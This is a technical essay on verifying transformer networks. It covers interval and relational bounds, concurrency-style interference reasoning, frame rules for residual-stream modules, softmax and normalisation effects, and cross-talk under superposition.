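Bounds in ordinary networks widen in the same way as in this deliberately unfavourable example. *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (2024) proves that passing intervals from layer to layer can widen them exponentially compared with the best possible intervals, even when each layer only rotates its input. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, measured the effect while splitting a verifier's work across two GPUs. Their method replaced more precise bounds with plain intervals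 at some inner neurons. The final bounds were unchanged in the shallowest networks they tested, which needed no replacements, but shifted by about 4 to 6 in a deeper network and by more than 700 in one deeper still. All these bounds were sound, but a bound that has shifted by 700 is unlikely to prove anything useful.

### Contracts that relate output to input

The remedy is a relational contract, whose guarantee relates the module's output to the particular input it received. In the first example the guarantee is *M*(*x*) = −*x*, so *x* + *M*(*x*) = 0, which is the exact answer. If we know only that *M*(*x*) is within 0.1 of −*x*, the sum still lies in [−0.1, 0.1]. An ordinary interval contract would bound *M*(*x*) by [−1.1, 0.1] and the sum by [−1.1, 1.1].

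For a module that isn't linear, a pair of linear bounds can serve as the relation. If

$$a\,h + b \;\le\; M(h) \;\le\; a'h + b'$$

for every permitted *h*, then the stream after the addition satisfies

$$(1+a)\,h + b \;\le\; h + M(h) \;\le\; (1+a')\,h + b'.$$

Suppose a module writes −max(0, *h*) to the stream, with *h* between −1 and 1. This removes positive values, so the true range afterwards is [−1, 0]. Adding the separate intervals for *h* and the module's output gives [−2, 1]. On this range of *h*, max(0, *h*) is at least *h* and at most (*h* + 1)/2, so the output lies between −(*h* + 1)/2 and −*h*. Adding *h* puts the new stream value between (*h* − 1)/2 and 0. The lower limit is smallest at *h* = −1, where it equals −1, so the linear bounds recover the exact range.

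Verifiers already use such relations inside a network. Vorobyov and Ilyushin explain that CROWN, the bounding method behind α,β-CROWN, bounds each output by linear functions of the original input, which preserves the connections between values across all the layers. *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks* (Mirman, Singh and Vechev, 2019) uses shared error terms for the same purpose. In the first example, we would write *x* as 0.5 + 0.5*e*, where *e* ranges from −1 to 1. The module's output is then −0.5 − 0.5*e*, with the same *e*, so the sum is zero.

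CoVeNN benefits from having few cuts. A cut between blocks also comes after the residual addition, so the addition happens inside a subnetwork, where the verifier can track how its two terms depend on each other. The verifier loses track of dependencies between values only at the cuts. For example, if an early subnetwork copies the same number from [0, 1] into two coordinates and a later one subtracts them, the result is always 0, but CoVeNN's intervals at the cut allow anything from −1 to 1. With at most three subnetworks, this can happen at most twice. If we instead verified every module of a transformer separately, using only intervals, it could happen at every addition.

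Relations take more memory than intervals, however. Intervals for a stream of *d* dimensions take 2*d* numbers. If linear bounds let each coordinate written depend on every coordinate read, they take about 2*d*² numbers. For *d* = 4,096, that is about 34 million per token position, not counting any dependence between positions. CoVeNN saves memory by reducing everything at a cut to intervals. A simple relation helps only if somebody knows which few coordinates or directions matter for the module.

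### Slices of depth

Each of CoVeNN's subnetworks is a run of consecutive layers. The tool placed its cuts so that each subnetwork would fit on the GPU, and it divided the network with 36 blocks into three because two subnetworks would have been too large. There is no reason to expect each subnetwork to do a distinct, recognisable job.

The statements at the cuts don't have this kind of meaning either, because they are lists of intervals for individual neurons. The intervals are computed for one image and a small range of changes to it, so a new image needs new ones. An older tool, Prophecy, used patterns of active and inactive neurons as its intermediate statements. According to Duong and colleagues, it works on a single layer that the user selects by hand, depends on training data and doesn't support residual networks.

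A contract for an interpreted module would have to be reusable. For example, "this head marks texts that contain a password" should hold for every such text. This contract concerns one head among many in the same layer, and a cut between layers can't isolate that head because the rest of the stream passes around it and other modules write to the same vector.

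## When does one module leave another module's guarantee intact?

Modules that write to the same vector raise the same problem as processes that share memory. Software verification has several ways to handle it, which differ in when the prover checks for interference and in how much a component's contract must specify about memory the component doesn't use.

### Checking every write against every proof

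Owicki and Gries (1976), in *An Axiomatic Proof Technique for Parallel Programs I*, start by verifying each process as if it ran alone. They write {*P*} *S* {*Q*} for the claim that if *P* is true before *S* runs, *Q* is true when *S* finishes. Their rule for processes that run in parallel is

$$\frac{\{P_1\}\,S_1\,\{Q_1\},\ \dots,\ \{P_n\}\,S_n\,\{Q_n\}\ \text{ are interference-free}}{\{P_1\wedge\dots\wedge P_n\}\ S_1\parallel\dots\parallel S_n\ \{Q_1\wedge\dots\wedge Q_n\}}$$

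where ∧ means "and". The proof of each process contains an assertion before every step and one at the end. The proofs are interference-free if no step of one process can make an assertion in another process's proof false. To check this, the prover lists the assertions of one process and the steps of another and goes through every pair.

In Owicki and Gries's simplest example, *x* starts at 0, one process adds 1 to it, and another adds 2, each in a single indivisible step. The obvious proof for the process that adds 1 uses the assertions *x* = 0 before the step and *x* = 1 after it. That proof fails the check because the other process may run first and make *x* equal to 2. Owicki and Gries therefore weaken the assertions. For the process that adds 1, *x* is 0 or 2 before the step and 1 or 3 after it. For the process that adds 2, *x* is 0 or 1 before the step and 2 or 3 after it. These assertions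 pass all four checks, and the only value that satisfies both final assertions is 3.

Owicki and Gries point out that when a check fails, either the program is wrong or the assertion was too strong. In the password example, the program is wrong, because the strongest assertion that still holds after the unrelated module's write is "at least 0.3 along *u*", which is too weak for the MLP.

The number of checks grows with the square of the number of modules. A model with 32 layers, each with 32 heads and an MLP, has 1,056 modules and so about 1.1 million ordered pairs. The fixed order of the layers rules out roughly half of them.

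### Stating the permitted interference in advance

Jones, in *Tentative Steps Toward a Development Method for Interfering Programs*, objected that this check comes too late. It needs finished proofs on both sides, so a failure can undo work that others have already built on. He put the interference into the specification instead. A rely-condition states which changes by other processes a process can tolerate, and a guarantee-condition states which changes it may make itself. Both compare two states, one before a change and one after it. Processes can run together if each one's guarantee-condition implies every other one's rely-condition:

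$$\mathrm{guar}_i(h,h')\;\Rightarrow\;\mathrm{rely}_j(h,h')\qquad\text{for all } i\neq j.$$

His example is a search for the lowest position in an array whose entry has some property. Several tasks search different parts of the array and share a variable *t*, the lowest position found so far. Each task relies on the array staying the same and on *t* never increasing. Each guarantees that it will change *t* only to a lower position whose entry has the property. So a task's work stays valid even if another task changes *t* partway through.

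If a specification has neither a rely condition nor a guarantee condition, Jones reads it as relying on other processes to change nothing and guaranteeing nothing about its own process's changes. Two processes with such specifications can't safely share a variable that either of them writes. A description of an attention head that covers only the head's own task is such a specification.

Rely-conditions must also be transitive, because other processes may take several steps in a row. The condition "the component along *u* falls by at most 0.5" is not transitive, because two modules can each lower the component by 0.4 and together lower it by 0.8. The prover has to either divide the 0.5 among the modules or forbid any of them to lower the component.

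When Jones made his search program more concrete, he had to prove again that its tasks could coexist. The abstract tasks had relied only on *t* never increasing. In the concrete version, two tasks each kept their own variable, and *t* became the smaller of the two. Each task now also relied on nothing else changing its variable, which does not follow from *t* never increasing. The same problem can arise with interpreted modules. Two contracts may be compatible as statements about features, such as "the text is French" and "the text contains a password", but conflict once each feature is a direction in the stream, because the two directions may overlap.

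### Frame conditions and the frame rule

A frame condition is the part of a contract that states what a component may change, and therefore what it leaves alone. *A Logical Analysis of Framing for Specifications with Pure Method Calls* (Banerjee, Naumann and Nikouei, 2018) illustrates it with two objects, *c* and *d*, that each store a number. A program stores 5 in *c*, then 6 in *d*, and we want to conclude that *c* still holds 5. To do so, we need to know that storing a number in *d* writes only to *d*'s memory, and that the statement "*c* holds 5" depends only on *c*'s memory. The memory on which a statement depends is its footprint. Banerjee and colleagues call the idea obvious and familiar but remarkably hard to formalise for programs that create and change objects as they run.

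Separation logic builds this reasoning into its notation. Reynolds, in *Separation Logic*, uses a "separating conjunction", *p* ∗ *r*, which states that *p* and *r* hold for disjoint parts of the memory. The frame rule then extends a proof about a small part of memory to a larger one:

$$\frac{\{p\}\;C\;\{q\}}{\{p * r\}\;C\;\{q * r\}}\qquad C \text{ modifies no variable that } r \text{ mentions.}$$

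The side condition concerns only named variables. The rule needs no such condition for memory cells, because a triple in separation logic already limits which cells *C* can touch. If *C* accesses a cell that *p* does not provide, the program faults, and a valid triple excludes faults. *Separation and Information Hiding* (O'Hearn, Yang and Reynolds) gives the example of a command that stores 7 at address *x*. No valid triple for this command has the precondition "true", since *x* might not point to allocated memory.

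Nothing in a transformer corresponds to a fault, because a module can read any coordinate of the stream and add to any other without halting the computation. So we can't infer a module's effect on the rest of the stream from a triple about that module. The prover has to determine that effect from the weights.

### Read maps and write subspaces

We now apply these ideas to the residual stream, deriving the results from the architecture rather than citing a theorem from the works above. For now, we omit normalisation and write *h* for the concatenated stream vectors at all token positions.

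A read map for module *i* is a matrix $R_i$ such that the module's output depends on *h* only through $R_i h$. A write subspace $W_i$ is a subspace that contains every vector the module can add to *h*. For an attention head, $R_i$ stacks the query, key and value matrices for every position, and the columns of the output matrix span $W_i$. For an MLP, $R_i$ is its first matrix, and the columns of its second matrix span $W_i$. If the module adds a constant bias vector, $W_i$ must also contain that vector.

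Let the matrix $Q_i$ pick out the part of the stream from which a later module, the consumer, reads module *i*'s result. In the password example, $Q_i h$ is the component of *h* along *u*. After module *i* writes, $Q_i h$ still includes what the stream already held there, so we include the rows of $Q_i$ in $R_i$. The contract is that if $R_i h$ lies in a set *A* before module *i* writes, then $Q_i h$ lies in a set *P* afterwards.

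Suppose that *A* holds at some earlier point in the network. Any other module *j* then has up to two obligations:

- *Input obligation.* If *j* writes after that point and before module *i* reads, then $R_i w = 0$ for every *w* in $W_j$.
- *Result obligation.* If *j* writes after module *i* reads and before the consumer does, then $Q_i w = 0$ for every *w* in $W_j$.

The proof is short. A write changes the stream from *h* to *h* + *w*. Under the input obligation,

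$$R_i(h+w) = R_i h + R_i w = R_i h,$$

so *A* still holds when module *i* reads, and the contract gives *P*. Under the result obligation, $Q_i(h+w) = Q_i h$ for the same reason, so no later write can take $Q_i h$ out of *P*. Other heads in the same layer read the same stream as module *i* and write alongside it, so they fall under the result obligation. Since addition can be done in any order, we may count their writes after module *i*'s. Going through the writes one by one shows that *P* holds when the consumer reads.

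If the columns of a matrix $O_j$ span $W_j$, the obligations become $R_i O_j = 0$ and $Q_i O_j = 0$. The prover can check these equations by multiplying weight matrices, without running the network on any text. If the products are zero, the frame condition holds for every input.

Writes to the stream add up, whereas an assignment in a program replaces the variable's old value. So a module that writes −0.7 along *u* before the password head runs does the same damage as one that writes it afterwards, unless another module cancels the write.

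One module can also disturb another's guarantee even when their write subspaces have no direction in common. Suppose module *i* writes multiples of (1, 0) and module *j* writes multiples of (1, 1). The subspaces meet only at zero, but a consumer that reads the first coordinate picks up both writes, while one that reads the first coordinate minus the second picks up only module *i*'s.

For a whole MLP, a nonzero write *w* can rarely satisfy the input obligation $R_i w = 0$. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* points out that a matrix of rank *d* reads every dimension of the stream, and that an MLP with four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions can easily have a first matrix of that rank. Only *w* = 0 then satisfies the obligation. A head whose queries, keys and values have 128 dimensions each reads at most 384 dimensions at a position, so in a stream of 4,096, other modules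 can write in at least 3,712 dimensions without affecting the head's output. The obligation is easier to satisfy for a small group of neurons than for the full MLP, because 50 neurons read at most 50 dimensions.

### How many results fit side by side

Suppose *k* modules each write to their own *r*-dimensional subspace of the stream at one position. Suppose each $Q_i$ recovers everything module *i* wrote and gives zero for the writes of all the others. Then *kr* is at most *d*.

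To see why, suppose that vectors $w_1, \dots, w_k$, one from each subspace, sum to zero. Multiplying the sum by $Q_i$ removes every term except $Q_i w_i$, so $Q_i w_i = 0$. Because $Q_i$ loses nothing that module *i* wrote, $w_i$ must be zero. This holds for every *i*, so the subspaces are linearly independent and their dimensions add up to *kr*, which cannot exceed *d*. A stream with 4,096 dimensions has room for 32 such modules if each writes to 128 dimensions.

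The limit applies to results that the stream must hold at the same time. Once the last consumer has read a result, another module could clear its subspace and a third could reuse it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of such clearing in trained models. O'Hearn and colleagues studied a similar situation in programs, where a memory manager hands cells to a client and later takes them back. They argue that a fixed division of memory handles such transfers poorly, so their rules let ownership change as the program runs. For a transformer, the equivalent frame conditions would reserve certain directions for a module only between certain layers.

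### Small leaks

Nearly orthogonal directions break the exact obligations but may break them only slightly. Write the module's output as $M_i(h) = m_i(R_i h)$, and let *L* be a Lipschitz constant of $m_i$, a number such that

$$\lVert m_i(a) - m_i(b)\rVert \le L\,\lVert a-b\rVert$$

for all permitted *a* and *b*. If another module writes *w*, call $\varepsilon = \lVert R_i w\rVert$ the leakage. Since the values that module *i* reads with and without the write differ by exactly $R_i w$,

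$$\lVert M_i(h+w) - M_i(h)\rVert \le L\,\varepsilon.$$

For example, suppose module *i* reads a single direction of length 1, and another module writes a vector of length 10 whose cosine with that direction is 0.02. The leakage is 0.2. If *L* is 3, module *i*'s output moves by at most 0.6, so the guarantee still holds if its margin was at least 0.6. A leak into the result after module *i* has written is simpler, because it adds $Q_i w$ directly to what the consumer reads. The password contract has a margin of 0.5 for this kind of leak.

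Both factors in the bound take work to obtain. For a ReLU MLP whose first matrix is the read map, *L* is at most the largest factor by which the second matrix can stretch a vector. *L* is harder to bound for an attention head, because its scores multiply a query by a key that both depend on the stream, so the scores become more sensitive as the stream vectors get longer. The prover can use a finite *L* only after proving a limit on the length of these vectors. Bounding the leakage also requires a limit on the length of *w* over all permitted inputs, which the longest write in a test set doesn't provide. The bound covers a single step, but leaks from many modules can build up over the depth of the network.

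### Paths through a third module

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defines noninterference for a system whose users issue commands and see outputs. One group of users does not interfere with another if deleting all of the first group's commands from any sequence of commands never changes what the second group sees. For example, if a file did not exist at the start, and the commands that create or change it do not interfere with a user, the system will always report to that user that there is no such file.

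Patching experiments that delete a module's writes are a similar test, but non-interference requires that nothing change for any permitted text.

The definition also covers indirect influence through a third module. Suppose module *j* writes to the second coordinate of the stream, module *k* copies the second coordinate to the first, and module *i* reads only the first. The product $R_i O_j$ is zero, so module *j* meets its obligations towards module *i*. Yet deleting *j*'s write changes what *i* reads, because *k* then copies a different value.

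If *k* had no reason to write to the first coordinate, the check on *k* would catch the problem, because $R_i O_k$ is not zero. But *i* may need *k*'s result as an input, in which case *k* has to write there and the prover has to rely on *k*'s contract to limit what arrives. That contract has its own assumption, which *j* may be able to break. So as well as checking all the pairwise products, the prover must show that the assumption of every module that supplies another holds, working backwards to the network's input.

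Goguen and Meseguer deliberately did not assume that interference is transitive. Even if *j* can affect *k* and *k* can affect *i*, *j* may be unable to affect *i*, because *k* may ignore or filter what it gets from *j*. They criticised methods that assume transitivity for producing many cases that can't occur. In *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, Rushby (1992) worked out the theory for policies that allow information to pass only through a designated intermediary. He proved an "unwinding theorem", which reduces a claim about whole sequences of commands to conditions on single steps, and argued that an earlier theorem of this kind was wrong. His setting is close to one where a module may affect another only through a supplier with a proved contract.

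### Softmax connects the positions

An attention head turns its scores $z_1, \dots, z_n$ for *n* positions into weights with the softmax function:

$$a_s = \frac{e^{z_s}}{e^{z_1}+\dots+e^{z_n}}.$$

The softmax denominator includes every score, so a change to the key at one position changes the attention weights at every position. Suppose a head attends to two positions with equal scores of 0, and their values are 1 and 0. The weights are 0.5 each and the output is 0.5. If another module then writes to the second position and raises its score to ln 9, about 2.2, the weights become 0.1 and 0.9 and the output falls to 0.1, although nothing at the first position has changed.

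The obligations above account for this because the read map includes the keys at every position. It would be a mistake to specify the head as "copies the value from the first position" and then check only the writes at that position.

Softmax weights are also never exactly zero, so a head that is supposed to read one position always reads a little from the others. If the intended position's score exceeds each of the others by at least *g*, the others together get a weight of at most $(n-1)e^{-g}$, where *n* is the number of positions. For 1,000 positions, this bound is about 4.5% when *g* = 10, and lowering it to 0.1% requires a *g* of about 13.8. Because the bound grows with *n*, a contract for such a head has to include a maximum text length.

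### Normalisation connects the coordinates

In most transformers, each module reads a normalised copy of the stream. RMS normalisation, a common form, divides the vector by its root mean square:

$$\mathrm{rms}(h) = \sqrt{\frac{h_1^2+\dots+h_d^2}{d}}.$$

Suppose the stream has two dimensions and holds (1, 1), and a module reads the first coordinate after the stream is divided by its root mean square. The root mean square is 1, so the module receives 1. Another module then changes the second coordinate to 7. The root mean square of (1, 7) is $\sqrt{(1+49)/2} = 5$, so the first module now receives 0.2, although the first coordinate of the stream is still 1. Without normalisation, the change would have left the first module's input, and therefore its guarantee, intact.

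The same thing can break the password contracts even if no other module writes along *u*. Suppose the MLP needs a component of at least 0.5 along *u* after normalisation. If another module raises the root mean square from 1 to 5, a component of 1 shrinks to 0.2 and the network outputs the answer.

In a stream with thousands of dimensions, a single write usually has a much smaller effect. A stream vector with 4,096 dimensions and a root mean square of 1 has length 64. If a module adds a vector of length 10 at right angles to it, the length grows to about 64.8, and every reading shrinks by about 1.2%. To cut the readings to a fifth, the added vector would have to be about 313 long. But a write leaves the stream's length unchanged only in special cases, so the frame condition for a normalised network involves every module.

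The prover can deal with this by adding bounds on the residual vector's length to the contract. If the root mean square stays between two positive numbers *a* and *b*, normalization turns a component *y* > 0 into a value between *y*/*b* and *y*/*a*. The upper bound *b* follows from the largest possible writes, because rms(*h* + *w*) is at most rms(*h*) + rms(*w*). The lower bound *a* is harder to prove, because writes can cancel.

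RMS normalisation leaves some guarantees intact. It divides the whole vector by one positive number, so it preserves the sign of each reading and the ratio between any two. A guarantee like "the component along *u* is positive" or "the component along *u* is larger than the one along *v*" therefore still holds. For the same reason, normalisation before the final matrix does not affect which token gets the highest score if the matrix has no bias. Layer normalisation, the older form, also subtracts the average of the coordinates. After either kind of normalisation, many models multiply each coordinate by a fixed factor. The subtraction and the multiplication are both linear, so the prover can include them in the read map.

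*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* describes a version of the architecture in which the MLP normalises its output before adding it to the stream. This limits the length of the vector the MLP writes, which helps with the leakage bound. But it also makes the amount the MLP writes in one direction depend on how much it writes in all the others. Removing normalisation from a trained model would make the simpler obligations sufficient.

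### A frame rule for probabilities

Everything so far concerns guarantees for all permitted inputs. A guarantee may instead concern a distribution of texts, for example that a head marks 99% of the texts that contain a password. Jereb and Simpson (2025), in *Safety, Relative Tightness and the Probabilistic Frame Rule*, prove a frame rule for programs whose variables have random values. It looks like the ordinary rule:

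$$\frac{\{\Phi\}\;C\;\{\Psi\}}{\{\Phi * \Theta\}\;C\;\{\Psi * \Theta\}}\qquad C \text{ modifies no variable that } \Theta \text{ mentions.}$$

But Φ ∗ Θ now means that both statements hold and that the variables in Φ are statistically independent of those in Θ. The two statements may share a variable only if its value is certain, because a quantity that varies cannot be independent of itself.

The rule needs no further side conditions because Jereb and Simpson require of a triple that, whenever Φ holds, *C* runs without reading a variable that has no value. Φ must therefore mention every variable whose initial value matters for Ψ. To show what goes wrong without this requirement, they use a program that replaces *X* by its remainder after division by 2. Suppose *X* and *Y* are both 0 with probability ½ and both 1 with probability ½. The precondition "true" mentions no variables, so if we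 allowed it, it would count as independent of anything we say about *Y*. The rule would then imply that *X* and *Y* are independent after the program has run, but they are still equal. A module's read map serves the same purpose as this requirement, since it lists everything the module's write depends on.

The main obstacle to activations satisfying the independence condition is that they are all functions of the same text. Two readings of the stream are independent only if the distribution of texts makes them so, and in ordinary text most properties are related. French text, for instance, has more accented letters than English text. Normalisation adds another link because both readings involve the same root mean square, which the rule would allow them to share only if it were constant. The rule's restriction to integer variables and countable sets of outcomes is a smaller obstacle, because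 the set of possible texts is countable and a computer stores activations as numbers with finitely many digits, which integers can encode.

Independence is more plausible for artificial data. If a researcher inserts passwords into texts at random, the presence of a password is independent of the text's language. The controlled case in *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?*, with independent hidden factors in orthogonal directions, is also close to what the rule requires. For natural text, conditional independence may be a better fit, because two features that are related overall may be unrelated among texts in the same language. Jereb and Simpson mention earlier work that extends probabilistic separation logic to conditional independence. Their own framework is not yet a complete system for proving programs correct, and they leave completing it to future work.

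If *C* does not modify the variables in Θ, their distribution stays the same and Θ remains true, even if they are not independent of the variables that *C* uses. Jereb and Simpson prove this separately, before they introduce independence. Multiplying probabilities does require independence. If two safeguards each miss 1% of harmful texts and their failures are independent, both miss the same text 0.01% of the time. Without independence, the figure can be as high as 1%.

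## How much do modules interfere when features outnumber dimensions?

Exact frame conditions limit a *d*-dimensional residual stream to *d* independent one-dimensional results. Superposition stores more features than that, so every read also contains a little of the other active features, which we call cross-talk. A module's guarantee holds only if the cross-talk stays within the contract's margin.

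### Cross-talk on one read

Suppose every feature has its own direction of length 1, chosen independently at random, and every active feature adds its direction to the stream once. If *s* other features are active along $\varphi_1,\dots,\varphi_s$, a module that reads along $\varphi_0$ gets

$$\varphi_0\cdot h = x_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{s}\varphi_0\cdot\varphi_j,$$

where $x_0$ is 1 if the module's own feature is active and 0 otherwise. The sum is the cross-talk. A random unit vector has squared components along *d* orthogonal directions that add up to 1, so each squared component averages 1/*d*. Each overlap therefore has mean 0 and variance 1/*d*. The *s* overlaps are independent once $\varphi_0$ is fixed, so their variances add up, and the cross-talk has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{s/d}$.

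Suppose 20 other features are active and the module treats its own feature as present when the read exceeds 0.5. With *d* = 768, the width of the early language model GPT-2 small, the cross-talk has a standard deviation of 0.16. The threshold is then 3.1 standard deviations away, and about 1 in 1,000 reads of an absent feature is wrong. With *d* = 4,096, the standard deviation falls to 0.07 and the error rate to about 4 in 10 trillion. Reads of a present feature fail at the same rate, when the cross-talk drops below −0.5. These figures follow from the random model, not from measurements on a trained network.

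*Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) derives the exact joint distribution of all the reads when each direction has normally distributed coordinates and the active features are chosen at random. Given the length of the stream vector, the reads of absent features are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation equal to that length divided by $\sqrt d$. A longer stream vector therefore makes all the reads noisier.

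Errors also cluster when several modules use the same read. Li and colleagues study a network with one gate for every pair of features. Each gate adds the two features' reads and reports that both are active if the sum exceeds 1.5, so one unusually large read can make many gates fail. In an extreme simulated case, with 1,024 features active out of a total that is a 193-digit number, they saw no errors in 4,096 random draws. The expected number of errors per draw was still about 2.8 × 10¹⁹, because very rare draws produce enormous numbers of errors. In a milder setting, the simulated draws gave an estimate of 0.063 errors per draw with a standard error of 0.011, while the exact value was 0.327. A test set can underestimate the average number of errors in the same way, even when the standard error is small.

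### The worst set of active features

The calculation for 20 active features assumes that which features are active is independent of their directions. A guarantee for every input can't rely on that assumption. With 10,000 features in 4,096 dimensions, there are about 50 million pairs, and the largest overlap between any two features is about 0.09. The simplest sound bound multiplies this overlap by 20 and gives 1.8, far above the threshold of 0.5. This bound guarantees correct reads only while at most five other features are active.

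The bound is loose, but the failure it describes can happen. A typical feature has an overlap of about 0.05 with each of the 20 features it overlaps most. If exactly those 20 are active and the feature itself is absent, the cross-talk is about 1, and the module treats the feature as present.

The simple bound falls below 0.5 only if the largest overlap is under 0.025. With random directions, this takes about 50,000 dimensions, even though 10,000 would give every feature its own orthogonal direction. If we accept an expected 0.01 errors in 10,000 reads of a random active set, about 1,800 dimensions are enough.

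Deliberately chosen directions can interfere much less than random ones. In 4,096 dimensions, the coordinate axes and the columns of a scaled Hadamard matrix together give 8,192 directions. The columns are orthogonal to each other and every entry is 1/64 or −1/64, so no two of the 8,192 directions overlap by more than 1/64. Twenty active features then cause cross-talk of at most 20/64, or about 0.31, whichever features they are. Superposition therefore doesn't rule out a guarantee that holds for every input, but the prover has to examine the actual directions.

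For random directions, Li and colleagues prove that their network of pairwise gates, with *k* active features out of *m*, needs a number of dimensions proportional to *k* log *m* to be correct on a random active set, and to *k*² log *m* to be correct on every active set. The result holds in the limit of large *k*, with log *k* small compared with log *m*. The extra factor of *k* arises because cross-talk from the worst set grows in proportion to *k*, while cross-talk from a random set grows only as $\sqrt k$.

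A claim about most texts can use the smaller figure if the features active in those texts are unrelated to the directions. If an attacker can choose the text, the larger figure applies unless the prover can show that no text activates the harmful sets.

### How leakage grows with depth

So far, the module has compared the value it reads with a threshold, so an error smaller than the margin doesn't affect its output. But in most transformer modules, small changes in the input also change the output, so errors can build up over the layers.

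Let $g_n$ be the stream after *n* blocks if no interference occurs, and $h_n$ the actual stream. Suppose each block has Lipschitz constant *L*, and interference within a block changes what it writes by at most *e*. Then

$$\lVert h_n-g_n\rVert \;\le\; (1+L)\,\lVert h_{n-1}-g_{n-1}\rVert + e.$$

The 1 is there because the residual connection carries the old deviation forward, and the *L* because the block reads the altered stream. If the two streams start out equal, repeated substitution gives

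$$\lVert h_n-g_n\rVert \;\le\; e\,\frac{(1+L)^n-1}{L}.$$

For *L* = 0.1, *e* = 0.01 and 48 blocks, the bound is 9.6. If the leakages only added up, the total would be at most 0.48. For *L* = 1, the bound is nearly 3 trillion.

Some networks reach this bound. In a one-dimensional stream where every block writes 0.1*h* and interference adds 0.01 at each block, the deviation after 48 blocks equals the formula's value of 9.6. If every block writes −0.1*h* instead, *L* is still 0.1, but each block removes a tenth of the deviation, so the deviation never exceeds 0.1. A Lipschitz constant limits the size of a block's response but not its direction. A proof that errors stay small in a deep network also needs the fact that some modules push the stream back towards its intended value.

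### Layers that remove the error

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, construct layers that do this. Their networks are plain stacks of MLP layers, with no attention or residual connections. Each feature *k* has a value $b_k$, which is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent, and at most *s* features are present at once. They call the features linearly represented with interference *ε* if every feature has a read vector $r_k$ such that, for the activation vector *a* of every input,

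$$\lvert r_k\cdot a-b_k\rvert<\varepsilon .$$

This condition can serve as the middle statement in the sequential rule. A weaker condition, often taken as the definition of a linear feature, requires only that some threshold separate the inputs with the feature from those without it. Hänni and colleagues show that this is too weak, because the two groups may lie arbitrarily close to the threshold. They give an example of two features that are each separable, but for which no single MLP layer can make "both are present" separable. So a linear classifier that detects a feature without error doesn't establish a usable interface between modules.

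Their results about layers have the form of contracts. If every read of the input is within $\varepsilon_{\text{in}}$ of the correct 0 or 1, every read of the output is within $\varepsilon_{\text{out}}$ of the value the layer should compute. One of their layers computes whether both features in a pair are present, for many pairs at once. Stacking such layers directly can make the interference grow exponentially, so they put a correction layer after each one. The correction layer works as follows:

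1. It reads every feature along its direction.
2. It assigns each feature a random set of about $\sqrt{d/s}$ neurons and a random sign at each of them. It adds the feature's read, with that sign, to each neuron in the set.
3. It rounds the total at each neuron to a whole number between −2 and 2. A staircase function built from ReLUs does the rounding. The staircase is flat within 1/3 of each whole number, so it removes any error smaller than that.
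4. Later layers read a feature by averaging over its neurons, with the signs taken into account.

The rounding gives a wrong value if the read errors at a neuron add up to more than 1/3. It can also do so if three or more active features share a neuron, because the correct total may then lie outside the range from −2 to 2. Hänni and colleagues control both problems by requiring, up to logarithmic factors,

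$$\varepsilon_{\text{in}}<\frac{d^{1/4}}{m^{1/2}s^{1/4}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad s<d^{1/3}.$$

The interference after correction is then about $\sqrt{s/d}$. When few features are active, the layer that combines pairs produces interference of about $1/\sqrt d$, which is small enough to correct as long as $m$ is at most about $d^{1.5}$.

The resulting theorem covers any Boolean circuit with *m* values per layer and depth at most polynomial in *m*. A network with twice the circuit's depth and width about $m^{2/3}s^2$, again up to logarithmic factors, computes the circuit on all but a negligible fraction of the inputs that keep at most *s* values active at every layer.

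The network's weights are random in these proofs, and the construction almost certainly works for any input fixed before they are drawn. If *s* stays constant as *m* grows, there is a single choice of weights that works for every input with *s* active features, because there are fewer than $m^s$ such inputs. This is compatible with the *k*² result of Li and colleagues, since an extra factor of *k* doesn't change the growth rate when the number of active features is constant.

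The theorem gives no minimum network size for the construction to work. In our example, which has 4,096 dimensions and 10,000 features, 20 of them active, each neuron in the correction layer serves about 35 features. The combined cross-talk in their reads has a standard deviation of about 0.41, which is more than the rounding can remove. By the same calculation, which isn't in the paper, reducing this to 0.1 while still storing more features than dimensions would take more than 200,000 dimensions. A trained network may use a scheme that needs fewer.

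In a residual network, a correction module would also have to write the difference between the cleaned vector and the old one, since its output is added to the stream instead of replacing it. It would need read directions for all the features that later modules use, because it would remove any other information in the stream as error.

### How many features a network can compute with

A network can store far more features than it can compute. The number of nearly orthogonal directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, but *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves that for a broad class of tasks, *n* neurons can compute at most on the order of *n*²/log *n* features.

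The proof counts the functions that the weights must be able to specify. If a layer must be able to put *m* features into any order, there are *m*! possible orders, so its weights must contain at least log₂(*m*!) bits. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with 8 bits per weight has about 134 million bits, enough for at most about 6.3 million features. Adler and Shavit prove a similar limit for tasks that ask for an arbitrary list of feature pairs. The argument applies to any architecture and activation function, and the bound grows at the same rate even if the network always gets a fixed fraction of inputs wrong, provided that fraction is below one half. Converting the bound from bits to neurons assumes square weight matrices with a constant number of bits per weight.

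The limit applies to tasks without a regular pattern. A network that only has to compute one fixed function needs no bits to specify that function, however many outputs the function has. The proof also uses the order of the outputs, and Adler and Shavit obtain a weaker limit when the order doesn't matter.

Their own construction comes close to the limit, computing *m*′ pairs without error using on the order of $\sqrt{m'}\log m'$ neurons per layer. Each output has its own random set of neurons, and both of its inputs go to that set. A further step averages out the noise, and thresholds then restore exact zeros and ones, so the construction can be repeated to any depth.

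Cross-talk in this scheme depends on how many outputs use each input. A feature that feeds thousands of outputs is active on a large share of the neurons whenever it is present. Adler and Shavit therefore treat widely used inputs separately and give each group of outputs its own rows and columns in the matrices. This satisfies the exact frame conditions between groups, and superposition occurs only within a group.

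The basic construction allows two active inputs. Allowing *v* active inputs multiplies the resources required by a factor of order *v*2^*v* log *m*. At *v* = 20, 2^*v* alone is about a million, so the construction doesn't help in our running example.

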